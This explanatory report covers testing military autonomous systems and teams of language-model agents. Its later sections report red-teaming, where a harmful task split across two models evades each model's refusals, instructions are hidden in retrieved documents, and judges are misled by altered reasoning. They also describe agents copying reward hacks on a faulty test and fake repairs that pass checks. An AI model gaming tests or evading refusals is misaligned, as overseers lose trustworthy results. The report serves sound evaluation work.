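In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense claims that runtime assurance allows "more aggressive exploratory testing". It expects testers to explore unusual cases safely and to continue a test after the backup has recovered the aircraft. In the February guidebook, the department is more cautious, warning that the agent, monitor and backup together form a more complicated system, which has more ways to fail and may show emergent behaviour of its own. It also warns that testers may find it harder to work out why something went wrong.

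The monitor protects against breaches of defined limits, but it also adds interactions that nobody may have considered. Suppose the backup controller turns an uncrewed aircraft away from the pilot and returns control to the agent once the gap is wide enough. The agent still favours the shortest route home, so it turns back towards the pilot and the monitor intervenes again. The aircraft weaves from side to side, which the pilot takes as a sign that it has found something.

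Two monitors can also interfere with each other. If both uncrewed aircraft come too close and both backups respond by climbing, the aircraft stay at the same height. Each aircraft would pass its own runtime assurance test, because its backup climbs on time whenever the other aircraft flies level.

The September guidebook's claim that runtime assurance broadens test coverage "without increased risk" is therefore too strong. Testers can justify bolder sessions once they have tested the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, first alone and then with several aircraft. The Department of Defense adds that if the backup is a person, testers must also check for problems with attention, fatigue and response time.

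A monitor also stops the agent before testers have seen the whole behaviour. To help them recover some of what they missed, the aircraft should record the commands the monitor rejected. Testers can then load the aircraft's last position and speed into a simulator, switch the monitor off, and find out what the agent would have done next. A monitor for flight limits does not prevent the mistake at the ridge, where every aircraft flies safely but ground goes unsearched.

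### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 show that a test can injure people or damage vehicles nearby even when no weapon is involved. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled off the California coast because of a software fault. While officials tried to fix it, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the boats.

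A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Reuters' source attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers.

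The collision shows the risk of a backup that only stops the vehicle. A stationary boat may be safe alone, but it becomes an obstacle when another boat is following. Each vehicle in a shared test needs a way to detect that another has stopped, and someone needs the authority and the means to halt them all.

The towing accident calls for a simpler protection. The Department of Defense recommends emergency stops and interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating in unsafe conditions. An interlock that physically disconnects the drone's engine before anyone attaches a tow line would protect the crew even if the software sent a wrong command. Planners who define a safety zone around the drone may easily forget the support crew, who have to enter it to do their work.

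Software trials need similar barriers, because during several AI evaluations in 2026 the systems under test affected computer systems outside the test.

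## Testing teams of language-model agents

The aircraft in the invented flight send each other positions and sightings in formats that engineers fixed in advance. Armed forces are also starting to equip headquarters staffs with teams of software agents that write to one another in ordinary language. Each agent combines a language model with a memory, tools such as database search, and a control program that calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. An agent called the orchestrator splits a request from the staff into tasks, delegates them to subagents and combines their answers.

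The Pentagon launched a prominent example, Agent Network, in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with three regional commands and uses technology from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. According to MeriTalk, the agents will support operational planning and predictive targeting under human supervision. The Pentagon says they will not select or strike targets autonomously. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the announcement gives no details of the tests.

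The binding rules may not supply those details either. A system that only presents options is not obviously a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

It has also become harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office and that its website names only its top two officials. Its existing programmes continue. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official from outside the project says that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge.

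### Three sound answers and a bad plan

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how valid supply, strike and reconnaissance plans can clash because each assumes different timings or positions for the same forces. It illustrates this with an invented command-post scenario.

A commander orders a missile strike on a mobile radar at first light, provided that one of the two uncrewed aircraft confirms the radar's position ten minutes beforehand. The orchestrator passes the order to three subagents.

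- The strike agent takes first light to mean the moment the sky begins to brighten, and sets the launch for 05:40.
- The reconnaissance agent takes it to mean sunrise, at 06:10, and schedules the check for 06:00.
- The supply agent also plans for sunrise, and keeps both aircraft on the ground to refuel until 05:45.

Each answer is a reasonable way to carry out the order. The orchestrator reports in its summary that an aircraft will check the position ten minutes before first light and that the missiles will launch at first light. The commander approves the summary because it matches the order. But the missiles launch 20 minutes before the check, while both aircraft are still refuelling. If the radar has moved, the missiles hit whatever is now at that position.

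Testers who graded the three answers separately would pass them all. Human planners would probably have settled the time by phone, but Richard and colleagues point out that this kind of check disappears when an orchestrator takes over the coordination.

### What testers can no longer assume

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, sorted them into four groups, and argue that language-model agents weaken all eight.

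| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can define the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | Agents choose their own sources and actions, and may gain tools or subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable, results stay valid and the goal stays fixed | Each step affects the next, memory builds up and agents reorder priorities |
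| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | One agent's input is whatever another agent writes |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Agents change over time, work quickly and delegate to one another |

The stability problem grows with the length of a task. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 95% chance of following its usual course at each step, regardless of what happened before. It will then complete a ten-step task in the usual way in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰).

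Test results can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the system will behave in service. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system behaves. If the methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one limited role, that testers can recognise when a plausible answer rests on a bad step, that software checks certain actions against fixed rules, or that results vary between runs by a known amount. Testers would also need to set an expiry date for the evidence.

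For the command post, a narrow claim might be that no missile can launch unless an aircraft has reported the radar's position in the past ten minutes. Software can enforce this rule no matter how the agents interpret "first light". Showing that "the agents plan strikes safely" would be much harder.

Four further claims concern the assembled system. Testers would need to show that:

- what they learned about individual agents still holds for the team, or that they can measure any difference and trace it to a design choice;
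- they can observe and describe what passes between the agents;
- they can trace a failure to its origin and know how errors spread;
- they can detect and describe any new capabilities or goals that emerge.

The first three have reasonably direct test procedures. For the fourth, Richard and colleagues mainly suggest watching for gradual changes in behaviour, such as in how agents use tools and coordinate, but nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm.

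The review covers only public documents. Its argument that agents undermine existing tests is based on reasoning about the agents' properties rather than on experiments. Experiments published since then provide some of the missing evidence, but none took place in a military headquarters.

### Changing the shape of the team

Testers can run the same scenarios with the agents arranged in different ways, using a covering array to limit the number of combinations of arrangements and other test conditions. They can also vary the underlying models, because agents that share a model may all make the same mistake.

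Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Messages Go Wrong* that how a team of agents is arranged can matter more than which model it uses. Their study covered more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, and their interference with messages took effect in 15,882 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams, where work passes down a line, and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. Switching to a flat team turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs into successes, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%.

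Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults at one stage, when an agent passed evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. The flat structure helped when the receiving agent could get the same evidence by another route. This doesn't mean that a headquarters should abandon its hierarchy, because a hierarchical team with a second route for important reports might do as well. Testers could include that arrangement.

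Smaller differences are hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent ways of coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose one arrangement succeeds 80% of the time and another 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

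independent runs of each. That is feasible for software alone but not with a human staff taking part. A comparison of success rates also does not explain why one arrangement fails.

### Disturbing the messages

To find out how failures develop, testers can place software between two agents and make it drop, delay, repeat, shorten or alter their messages. They then compare the results with undisturbed runs.

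The most worrying faults in Zhou and colleagues' experiments were those the system did not flag. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76.2%. Conventional software often rejects an incomplete message because a required field is empty, but a language model can process a paragraph that lacks its most important sentence and continue.

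The *AgentPerturb* (2026) test framework disturbs the information agents receive. The paper reports that performance depended more on where the disturbance occurred than on its type, and that agents often passed on altered information without detecting the changes. Some disturbed runs succeeded but used much more computing. Because a correct plan is useless if it arrives after the launch time, testers should record time and computing as well as success.

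Testing with message faults alone would not reveal the problem in the command-post scenario, where every message arrived complete. Testers also need to make messages less clear but still readable, such as by replacing "06:10" with "first light". If the launch time changes, they have found a phrase that the agents interpret differently.

### Planting an error and following it

Testers can also give one agent a known error, such as a false radar position, and record which agents repeat, correct or worsen it. This reveals more than grading the final plan, which may be correct because an agent caught the error or because the error happened not to matter in that test.

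Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use such tests to predict how errors will spread. They run each task with and without a planted error and measure how much each agent's input and output change between the two runs. From this they estimate how much of an error each agent passes on. They track several types of error at once, but in a simplified version with one number per agent, the estimated effect on the final answer is the product of the shares passed on along each route, added up over all routes.

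Suppose the reconnaissance agent reports a false position, and a planning agent passes on 80% of the error. One route then goes through a checking agent that lets 25% through, and another goes straight to the orchestrator, which adopts 60%. With these invented figures, the effect on the final plan is

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68.

A perfect checker would reduce this only to 0.48. Closing the direct route would reduce it to 0.20, so the engineers should do that first.

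Yu and colleagues tested the method on six team arrangements and three models. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly errors should affect the final answer, then checked this ranking against the measured one. The average correlation was 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical prediction. They also used the method to choose which agent should receive extra reference material. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without the material, and used 16% more text.

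The tasks were factual questions with known answers, whereas a battle plan often has no single correct version. A language model scored the differences between runs, so its mistakes affect the estimates.

Testers have to imagine a fault before they can plant it. Richard and colleagues suggest working through a published list of 14 ways teams of agents fail, and using STPA, the hazard analysis method, to choose where to plant each fault. Testers also need to keep track of the faults they plant. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels each planted fault in the log of the run, while the one in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps a separate record. With a separate record, testers can check whether an investigator who has not seen it can find the fault, before anyone relies on logs and replays to explain real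 unexpected behaviour.

### Attacking the whole team

In red-teaming, testers play the enemy and try to make a system do harm. Developers often attack one model at a time, but a team can have weaknesses that none of its members has. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave early evidence of this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They succeeded 43% of the time when they divided a harmful programming task between two models, but no more than about 3% of the time with either model alone.

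Those models are now old, and an adversary deliberately chose which model did each task, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a headquarters team would go wrong by accident. But the experiment shows that relying on each model to refuse harmful tasks is not enough, because a model may not recognise that a harmless-looking task is part of a harmful one.

To test agents in a headquarters, testers could give them contradictory orders, take over one subagent, or hide an instruction in a document the agents are likely to retrieve. They should also test ordinary failures, such as losing a database halfway through planning. Red-teaming can expose serious weaknesses quickly, but only in the scenarios testers try, and Richard and colleagues found no publicly reported standard method for attacking assembled systems. They favour reopening the safety assessment whenever agents join or the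 structure changes, since approving a new agent in isolation does not show how the team will behave.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also influence one another to misbehave when no enemy is involved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

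When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a reviewed cheat still cheated. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been marked as accepted.

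Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because Vaid controlled only the position of the first cheat, not which agents saw the later ones. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

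An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed and shows how to do it, and Vaid's results support both as explanations for why agents copy cheats. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI rival, so testers should not assume that any company's models are immune.

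Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Testers therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often agents would cheat in a headquarters, but they can reuse the test design. Suppose software accepts a strike plan only if it includes the time an aircraft confirmed the target. One agent enters the time of a check that hasn't happened yet, the software accepts the plan, and other agents fill in their plans the same way. Testers could build this flaw into a simulated headquarters and compare agents working alone with agents that can see accepted plans. They could also try removing rejected plans from the shared record, which Vaid suggests but has not tested.

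The same experiment would also test for a possible drawback of a flat team. Extra routes between agents can deliver a message that was lost on another route, but they may also let more agents see a bad example.

### The supervisor nobody has assessed

The Pentagon's main safeguard for Agent Network is that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues leave human supervision out of their assessment of methods because studying it requires experiments with people, which the practices they reviewed do not include. They add that nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first knowing how reliable the system is.

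They warn that a high approval rate is ambiguous, because officers approve more plans both when the agents improve and when approval becomes routine. They want test teams to record when and why officers reject a recommendation.

Testers can separate the two explanations by mixing faulty plans with sound ones. In a hypothetical trial, officers review 200 plans, 20 of which contain a planted contradiction. They approve all 180 sound plans and 15 of the faulty ones. Their approval rate is 97.5%, as it might be with a very reliable system, but they have caught only a quarter of the faulty plans. Testers should repeat the trial at the speed at which the agents will produce options in service, since an officer who finds a contradiction in five minutes may miss it in 20 seconds.

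They should also vary what the officer can see. In the command-post scenario, extra time would not help a commander who received only the summary, because the 05:40 launch time and the 06:00 check appear only in the subagents' answers.

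## Recognising, reproducing and explaining an unexpected behaviour

When an uncrewed aircraft does something odd in an exploratory session, testers have no description of the error to check against, as they would if they had planted a contradiction in a battle plan. They have to notice the behaviour, decide whether it is wrong, reproduce it and find out why it happened.

### Noticing that something is wrong

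Most violations of a system's requirements do not make it crash, according to *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models* (2019), yet engineers often rely on crashes to detect software failures. Robot behaviour is also hard to judge because several responses can be correct, which *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) says blurs the line between correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour. For example, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link might reasonably climb, turn back or wait.

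Testers therefore have to combine several partial oracles. The easiest to use is a written prediction. Before each run, the pilot, a tester and an engineer each write down what they expect the aircraft to do at the main decision points, without consulting one another. A useful prediction is specific, such as "If one aircraft loses its link, the other will climb within ten seconds", because almost any flight would fit a vague one such as "The aircraft will cooperate".

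Written predictions also protect against hindsight bias, because they record what people expected before they knew the outcome. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board concluded that there was enough evidence at the time to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias.

Testers can also write rules that must always hold, such as the invented 500 m minimum distance between aircraft, and have software check every recording against them. Tuzikov (2026) notes in *RoboBugBench*, a set of real faults in robot navigation software, that a robot can satisfy a "no collision" rule by standing still. Each safety rule therefore needs a second rule that requires progress, such as the team searching every area within 20 minutes (also an invented figure).

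Another approach is to compare runs that ought to match. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names two influential versions. In differential testing, testers give the same scenario to two versions of a system. In metamorphic testing, they change the scenario in a way that should have a predictable effect, or none. For example, they might rotate the map, wind and starting positions by 90 degrees and check that the flight path rotates with them. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) applies this method to drones, because it can be very difficult to decide whether an autonomous system's behaviour meets its requirements. Before comparing runs, testers should repeat one unchanged scenario many times to learn how much identical runs differ by chance.

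Software can also learn what ordinary flights look like and flag the rest. Most of its alerts may be false if harmful flights are rare. In an invented example, 5 flights in 1,000 are harmful, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It would produce about 54 alerts, only four of them for harmful flights. Richard and colleagues add that software which keeps updating its model of normal behaviour may come to treat a slow deterioration as normal and raise no alarm.

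Finally, operators can report when something surprises them. This is valuable because they notice things that nobody thought to measure. It fails in the case at the ridge, however, because the pilot had already found a false explanation for the relay climb and so was not surprised by it.

| Partial oracle | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Written prediction | Everyone expects the same wrong thing | The person predicting misunderstood the system |
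| Rule that must always hold | Harm that no rule mentions | An aircraft crosses a limit for an instant while already moving away |
| Comparison of matching runs | A fault that affects both runs equally | Nobody rotated the sun with the map, and it shines into a camera |
| Anomaly detection | A harmful habit so common that it looks normal | A sensible response to rare weather |
| Operator's surprise | The operator has a false explanation that fits | Normal behaviour surprises a newcomer |

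Some teams may want a language model to review the recordings. Richard and colleagues report that models used as judges can change their verdicts when testers reword the instructions without changing the meaning. In an experiment they cite, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

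### Triage

Before anyone changes a setting, the testers should save the recordings and software versions and write down the crew's account. They can then work through four possible causes, starting with the easiest to check.

1. **The test itself.** A simulator error, a badly written script or a misread instrument may have produced the behaviour.
2. **A plain fault.** One part did not meet its own specification. Engineers can usually show this by testing the part alone.
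3. **An overlooked condition.** One part worked as designed, but in circumstances that the designers left out, like the self-driving car in the cornfield. Testing that part alone in the same circumstances should reproduce the behaviour.
4. **An interaction.** The behaviour appears only when two or more parts, or people, affect each other.

Testers should keep looking after they find one cause, because accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns have several. An ordinary radio fault, for example, may do harm only because of how pilots respond to it.

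Test artefacts are common in simulation. *SensoDat* (2024), a collection of sensor data from simulated self-driving cars, comes with a warning that the test code alone may cause an inconsistent result, even when the system has no fault. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes repeating each failure in three simulators. The researchers count a failure as real if it occurs in all three, and as simulator-dependent and invalid if it occurs in only one or two.

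That rule works best when the simulators have equivalent capabilities, as the researchers require. Applying it to human-machine teams without checking this would be unwise. If only one of three simulators has a real pilot, the mistake at the ridge will appear only there, and the rule would discard a genuine hazard.

Once the testers have a likely cause, somebody has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful, harmless or useful. The outcome of one run is a poor guide because, as Porter and colleagues point out, a good decision rule sometimes fails in an unusual case and a bad one sometimes succeeds by luck. A "harmless" label should be provisional, because a behaviour such as a relay climb becomes harmful if a pilot reads meaning into it or a missile battery mistakes it for a threat.

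Harmful behaviour is not always fixable. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) distinguish three kinds of problem: those engineers can fix outright, those they can reduce only by making something else worse, and those users must endure. They suspected a trade-off behind two accidents where Tesla cars on Autopilot hit stationary fire engines. The cars' radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers apparently had the software ignore them and left the driver to watch for real obstacles. Braking for every such signal would have caused needless and possibly dangerous stops.

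Different people should make these judgements. Testers could make the first classification, the test's safety officer could decide whether flying continues, and engineers could establish the cause. Experienced operators can judge whether the behaviour would help or harm a mission, and the programme manager can then choose which repair to fund. But a manager who would have to pay for a repair should not be able to relabel a harmful behaviour as harmless without the operators' agreement.

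### Recording what the machine and the crew knew

To explain a machine's decision, testers need at least a record of the information it received and what it did in response. Porter and colleagues argue that people should not keep this record by hand, even in a small test. A note-taker might write "behind ridge, light cloud" for two flights that differ in hundreds of sensor readings. The software may respond differently to each flight, and anyone relying on the notes would then think it was behaving at random.

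As a remedy, they propose the built-in recording that would also supply the data for their joint exercise, which they call BIRD (built-in infrastructure for recording data). Its main advantage for diagnosis is that it can save the steps between input and action. Sparrow and colleagues show why these steps matter, using the example of a radar that is supposed to alert its operator to threats. Suppose the operator keeps missing one type of threat. The radar may not detect it. The software may misclassify it, decide that an alert is unnecessary, or present the alert ineffectively. Or the operator may overlook a good alert. An observer would see the same missed threat in all five cases. Testers could tell them apart with a log of detections, classifications, decisions and screen contents, and a record of where the operator was looking.

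In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends this sort of recording, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation". It expects the recordings to help engineers distinguish a coding error from an inadequate algorithm, insufficient training data or a faulty sensor. But it concedes that "resources are lacking", and refers testers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI rather than to a tool. It also warns that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts and that the recordings may still not make an AI component understandable.

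The design of the system affects how much testers can learn from a recording. Porter and colleagues note that in a neural network it is unclear which internal values are worth saving. If a system has separate modules, testers can record what passes between them. Recording takes computing time, which may change the behaviour of software that depends on precise timing, so testers should repeat some runs with most of the recording switched off.

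The clocks used for the crew's records and the machine's have to be synchronised. If the flight-control recorder's clock runs two seconds ahead of the display's, a pilot who turned one second before a warning will seem to have turned one second after it, and so to have ignored it. Once the clocks are aligned, analysts can set out three timelines side by side: where everything really was, where the machine's software placed it, and where the pilot believed it was. The pilot should describe that belief before seeing the recording, because the recording will influence their memory.

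### Running it again with one thing changed

*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have happened. Testers can check such a claim because a program, unlike history, can be rerun. They rerun it with an intervention, which *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) describes as forcing one or more variables to chosen values without changing the mechanisms that control the others.

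A rerun may end differently even if the testers change nothing. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), identical test inputs to a mobile robot may lead to different outcomes because computing times and message delays vary. The weather can have a similar effect. In an F-16 simulation in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025), random disturbance could put the aircraft into any of four states at one point, one of which always led to a breach of its G-force limit.

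Testers therefore have to compare rates, and a few repeats may not be enough. If a dangerous approach occurs in 9% of runs, there is a 62% chance that five repeats will show none. Testers need 32 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

They can save time by restarting the simulation from just before the event. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a procedure for software agents:

1. Repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step, and check that every observation matches the original exactly.
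2. Replace the agent's next action with a different one.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself to the end of the task.
4. Do this five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, and subtract one success rate from the other.

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five with the original, the difference is 60 percentage points. That is a useful clue, but with so few runs it could easily be due to chance. The procedure also requires an environment that testers can restore exactly, which rules out live flights.

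Software can help choose what to change. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that takes a failed simulation run and finds changes to its timed inputs that would have made it pass. For the invented flight, such a tool might find that an aircraft would have kept its distance if the radio had recovered three seconds sooner.

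### Locating an interaction

Suppose testers in a simulator notice that an uncrewed aircraft sometimes comes within 500 m of the crewed one. They suspect two errors: the simulated pilot sometimes turns across the uncrewed aircraft's route home without first checking the distance between them, and the uncrewed aircraft reports its position several seconds late after a weak radio signal. The testers can switch each error on or off, so they run 200 flights with each of the four combinations. All figures in this example are invented.

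| | Position reports arrive on time | Position reports arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot checks before turning | 0 of 200 | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Pilot turns without checking | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

If the two errors caused dangerous approaches independently, a flight with both would be safe only if neither caused one. The expected rate would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199,

or about 2%, which is 4 flights in 200. The testers saw 18. The excess is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error that runs from roughly 3 to 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

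The count shows that the errors interact, but not how. To find out, the testers keep both errors and change one other part at a time. For comparison, the last two rows of the next table repeat the results with one error corrected.

| Change | Dangerous approaches in 200 flights |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Remove the other uncrewed aircraft | 17 |
| Replace the route software with a fixed route home | 16 |
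| Mark late positions as old on the pilot's display | 3 |
| Make position reports arrive on time | 2 |
| Make the pilot check before turning | 2 |

The other aircraft and the route software make no clear difference. Marking old positions on the display removes most of the danger even though the reports still arrive late, so the late reports must cause danger by misleading the pilot. Normally, a pilot who turns carelessly sees the gap closing on the display and corrects the turn. A pilot who checks first leaves a wide margin, so a late report rarely matters. When a pilot turns carelessly and the report is late, the display shows a safe gap that no longer exists.

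Correcting the reports prevents 16 of the 18 approaches, and so does correcting the pilot. These add up to more than 18, so it would be wrong to divide the blame into shares. Sparrow and colleagues describe another failure that belongs to neither side, in which the person and the machine each follow a plan that would have worked if the other had followed it too.

Changing one part at a time can mislead in other ways. Removing the crewed aircraft would also end the dangerous approaches, but only by making them impossible, so replacing a part with a working substitute is usually more informative than removing it. If either of two faults is enough to cause the behaviour, correcting only one will seem to have no effect, and the testers will have to correct both together.

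The same method works on a machine's internal processing. Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards through the stages and varying the recorded data at each one to find where a decision went wrong. They also want testers to disable or degrade whole modules in simulation and measure how performance changes.

### When people learn between runs

The simulated pilot in this example has no memory of earlier flights, but a real pilot who has narrowly missed another aircraft will check the gap next time. If testers use the old display first and the new one second, the dangerous approaches may disappear even if the new display is useless.

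Replaying a real pilot's recorded commands does not solve the problem, because the recording is reliable only until the display differs from what the pilot saw. After that point, the pilot would have reacted differently.

Testers can instead assign pilots to the two displays at random and use only each pilot's first encounter with the problem. But if the true rates are 9% and 2%, they would need about 160 pilots per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can reduce this number by starting the simulation at the critical moment, with a late position already on the screen and a reason to turn. If 60% of pilots turn into danger with the old display and 10% with the new one (invented rates), about a dozen pilots per display would be enough. However, pilots may become suspicious when a flight starts in the middle, and the result no longer measures how often the danger would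 arise in service.

Language-model agents that keep a memory also learn between runs, but testers can save and restore that memory. Richard and colleagues describe how testers can find out which memories affect an agent's behaviour by changing its stored memories while leaving its tools and surroundings alone. They warn that a replay reproduces only the exchanges the recorder captured.

### Repairing the fault and keeping the case

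For a confirmed problem like the late position reports, the team can change the design, the procedure or the training. Engineers could mark old positions on the display. Commanders could require pilots to ask for a new position report before crossing an aircraft's route home. Instructors could show pilots what a late report looks like. The display change is the best first choice, because it helps even when the pilot forgets to check. Training alone would leave the display showing a safe gap that no longer exists.

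Porter and colleagues warn that adding more training data to fix a fault in a learned model has little guarantee of working and may disrupt behaviour that was previously stable.

A repair can also hide a failure without removing its cause. Tuzikov wrote 11 such fake repairs for the robot navigation software, and all 11 passed the benchmark's simulated tests, which checked each run separately against set limits. Tuzikov also compared the spread of results with that from a properly repaired robot. With a strict standard for rejecting a repair, this comparison rejected four of the fakes and none of five genuine repairs. With a looser standard, it rejected seven fakes but also one genuine repair.

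The tests missed the rest because they did not record the information that would have exposed them. In one case, the software accepted a new setting, reported success and stored the value where nothing would use it. The robot moved normally, and the tests did not record which value the software was using. Engineers who check a repair should therefore record whether it changed the mechanism they identified, as well as whether the failure has stopped.

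Once a fault is repaired, the case that revealed it becomes a regression test, which the team repeats after every later change. The test should include the starting state, the disturbances, the software versions, the simulated pilot's settings and a pass criterion. It should also include neighbouring scenarios, so that developers cannot pass it by correcting only the original case. Tuzikov uses two sets of checks, one to show that the fault is gone and another to show that what worked before still works.

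The criterion for accepting a repair has to allow for chance. Tuzikov required a repaired robot to pass all three runs, and calculates that a correct repair with a 90% chance of passing each run would fail this test about a quarter of the time. Three runs are also too few to detect a rare fault. In the worked example, the unrepaired team would complete three flights without a dangerous approach 75% of the time. A better rule would allow up to four dangerous approaches in 100 simulated flights. A team with the original 9% rate would pass only about 5% of the time, while a repaired team with a 2% rate would pass about 95% of the time.

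Repeating every saved case after every update soon becomes expensive, and Porter and colleagues see "no clear path forward" to regression testing that is robust, cheap and quick. They recommend deciding how much to do through a risk assessment that considers how easily a small change could disturb the system's emergent behaviour. For systems that accumulate memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and periodically giving it the same inputs as the version in service. If their responses begin to differ, testers know that something has changed, even if nobody has declared an update.

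A repair can pass the old test and still cause a problem elsewhere. After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders put their launchers on standby, which helped to cause the loss of the F/A-18. In the invented flight, pilots who see positions marked as old might keep asking the aircraft for new ones. Those requests could crowd a weak radio link and delay the reports further, or distract the pilot from an area that nobody is searching. After each repair, testers should hold a new exploratory session around the part that changed, with pilots who have had time to get used to it.

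## When to stop, and what finding nothing shows

Testers could keep holding new sessions after every repair, but eventually somebody has to end the campaign and decide what its results mean. If the flights resembled real missions, a long series in which nothing went wrong puts an upper limit on how often the team is likely to fail, but it does not prove that the team is safe.

### The rule of three

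Suppose the team has the same chance p of failing on every mission, and it completes n independent test runs without a failure. The probability of such a clean series is (1 − p)ⁿ, the expression used earlier for the chance of missing a rare behaviour. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers look for the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

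n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a team completes 300 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a team with a higher rate would do this less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the limit is 3 divided by the number of runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

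A limit of 1% may be far too high, because it would allow 20 failures a year if squadrons flew 2,000 such missions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but rarely in flight.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, where the limits are much looser. If only 40 of the 300 flights were at night, the limit for night flights is 3/40, or 7.5%.

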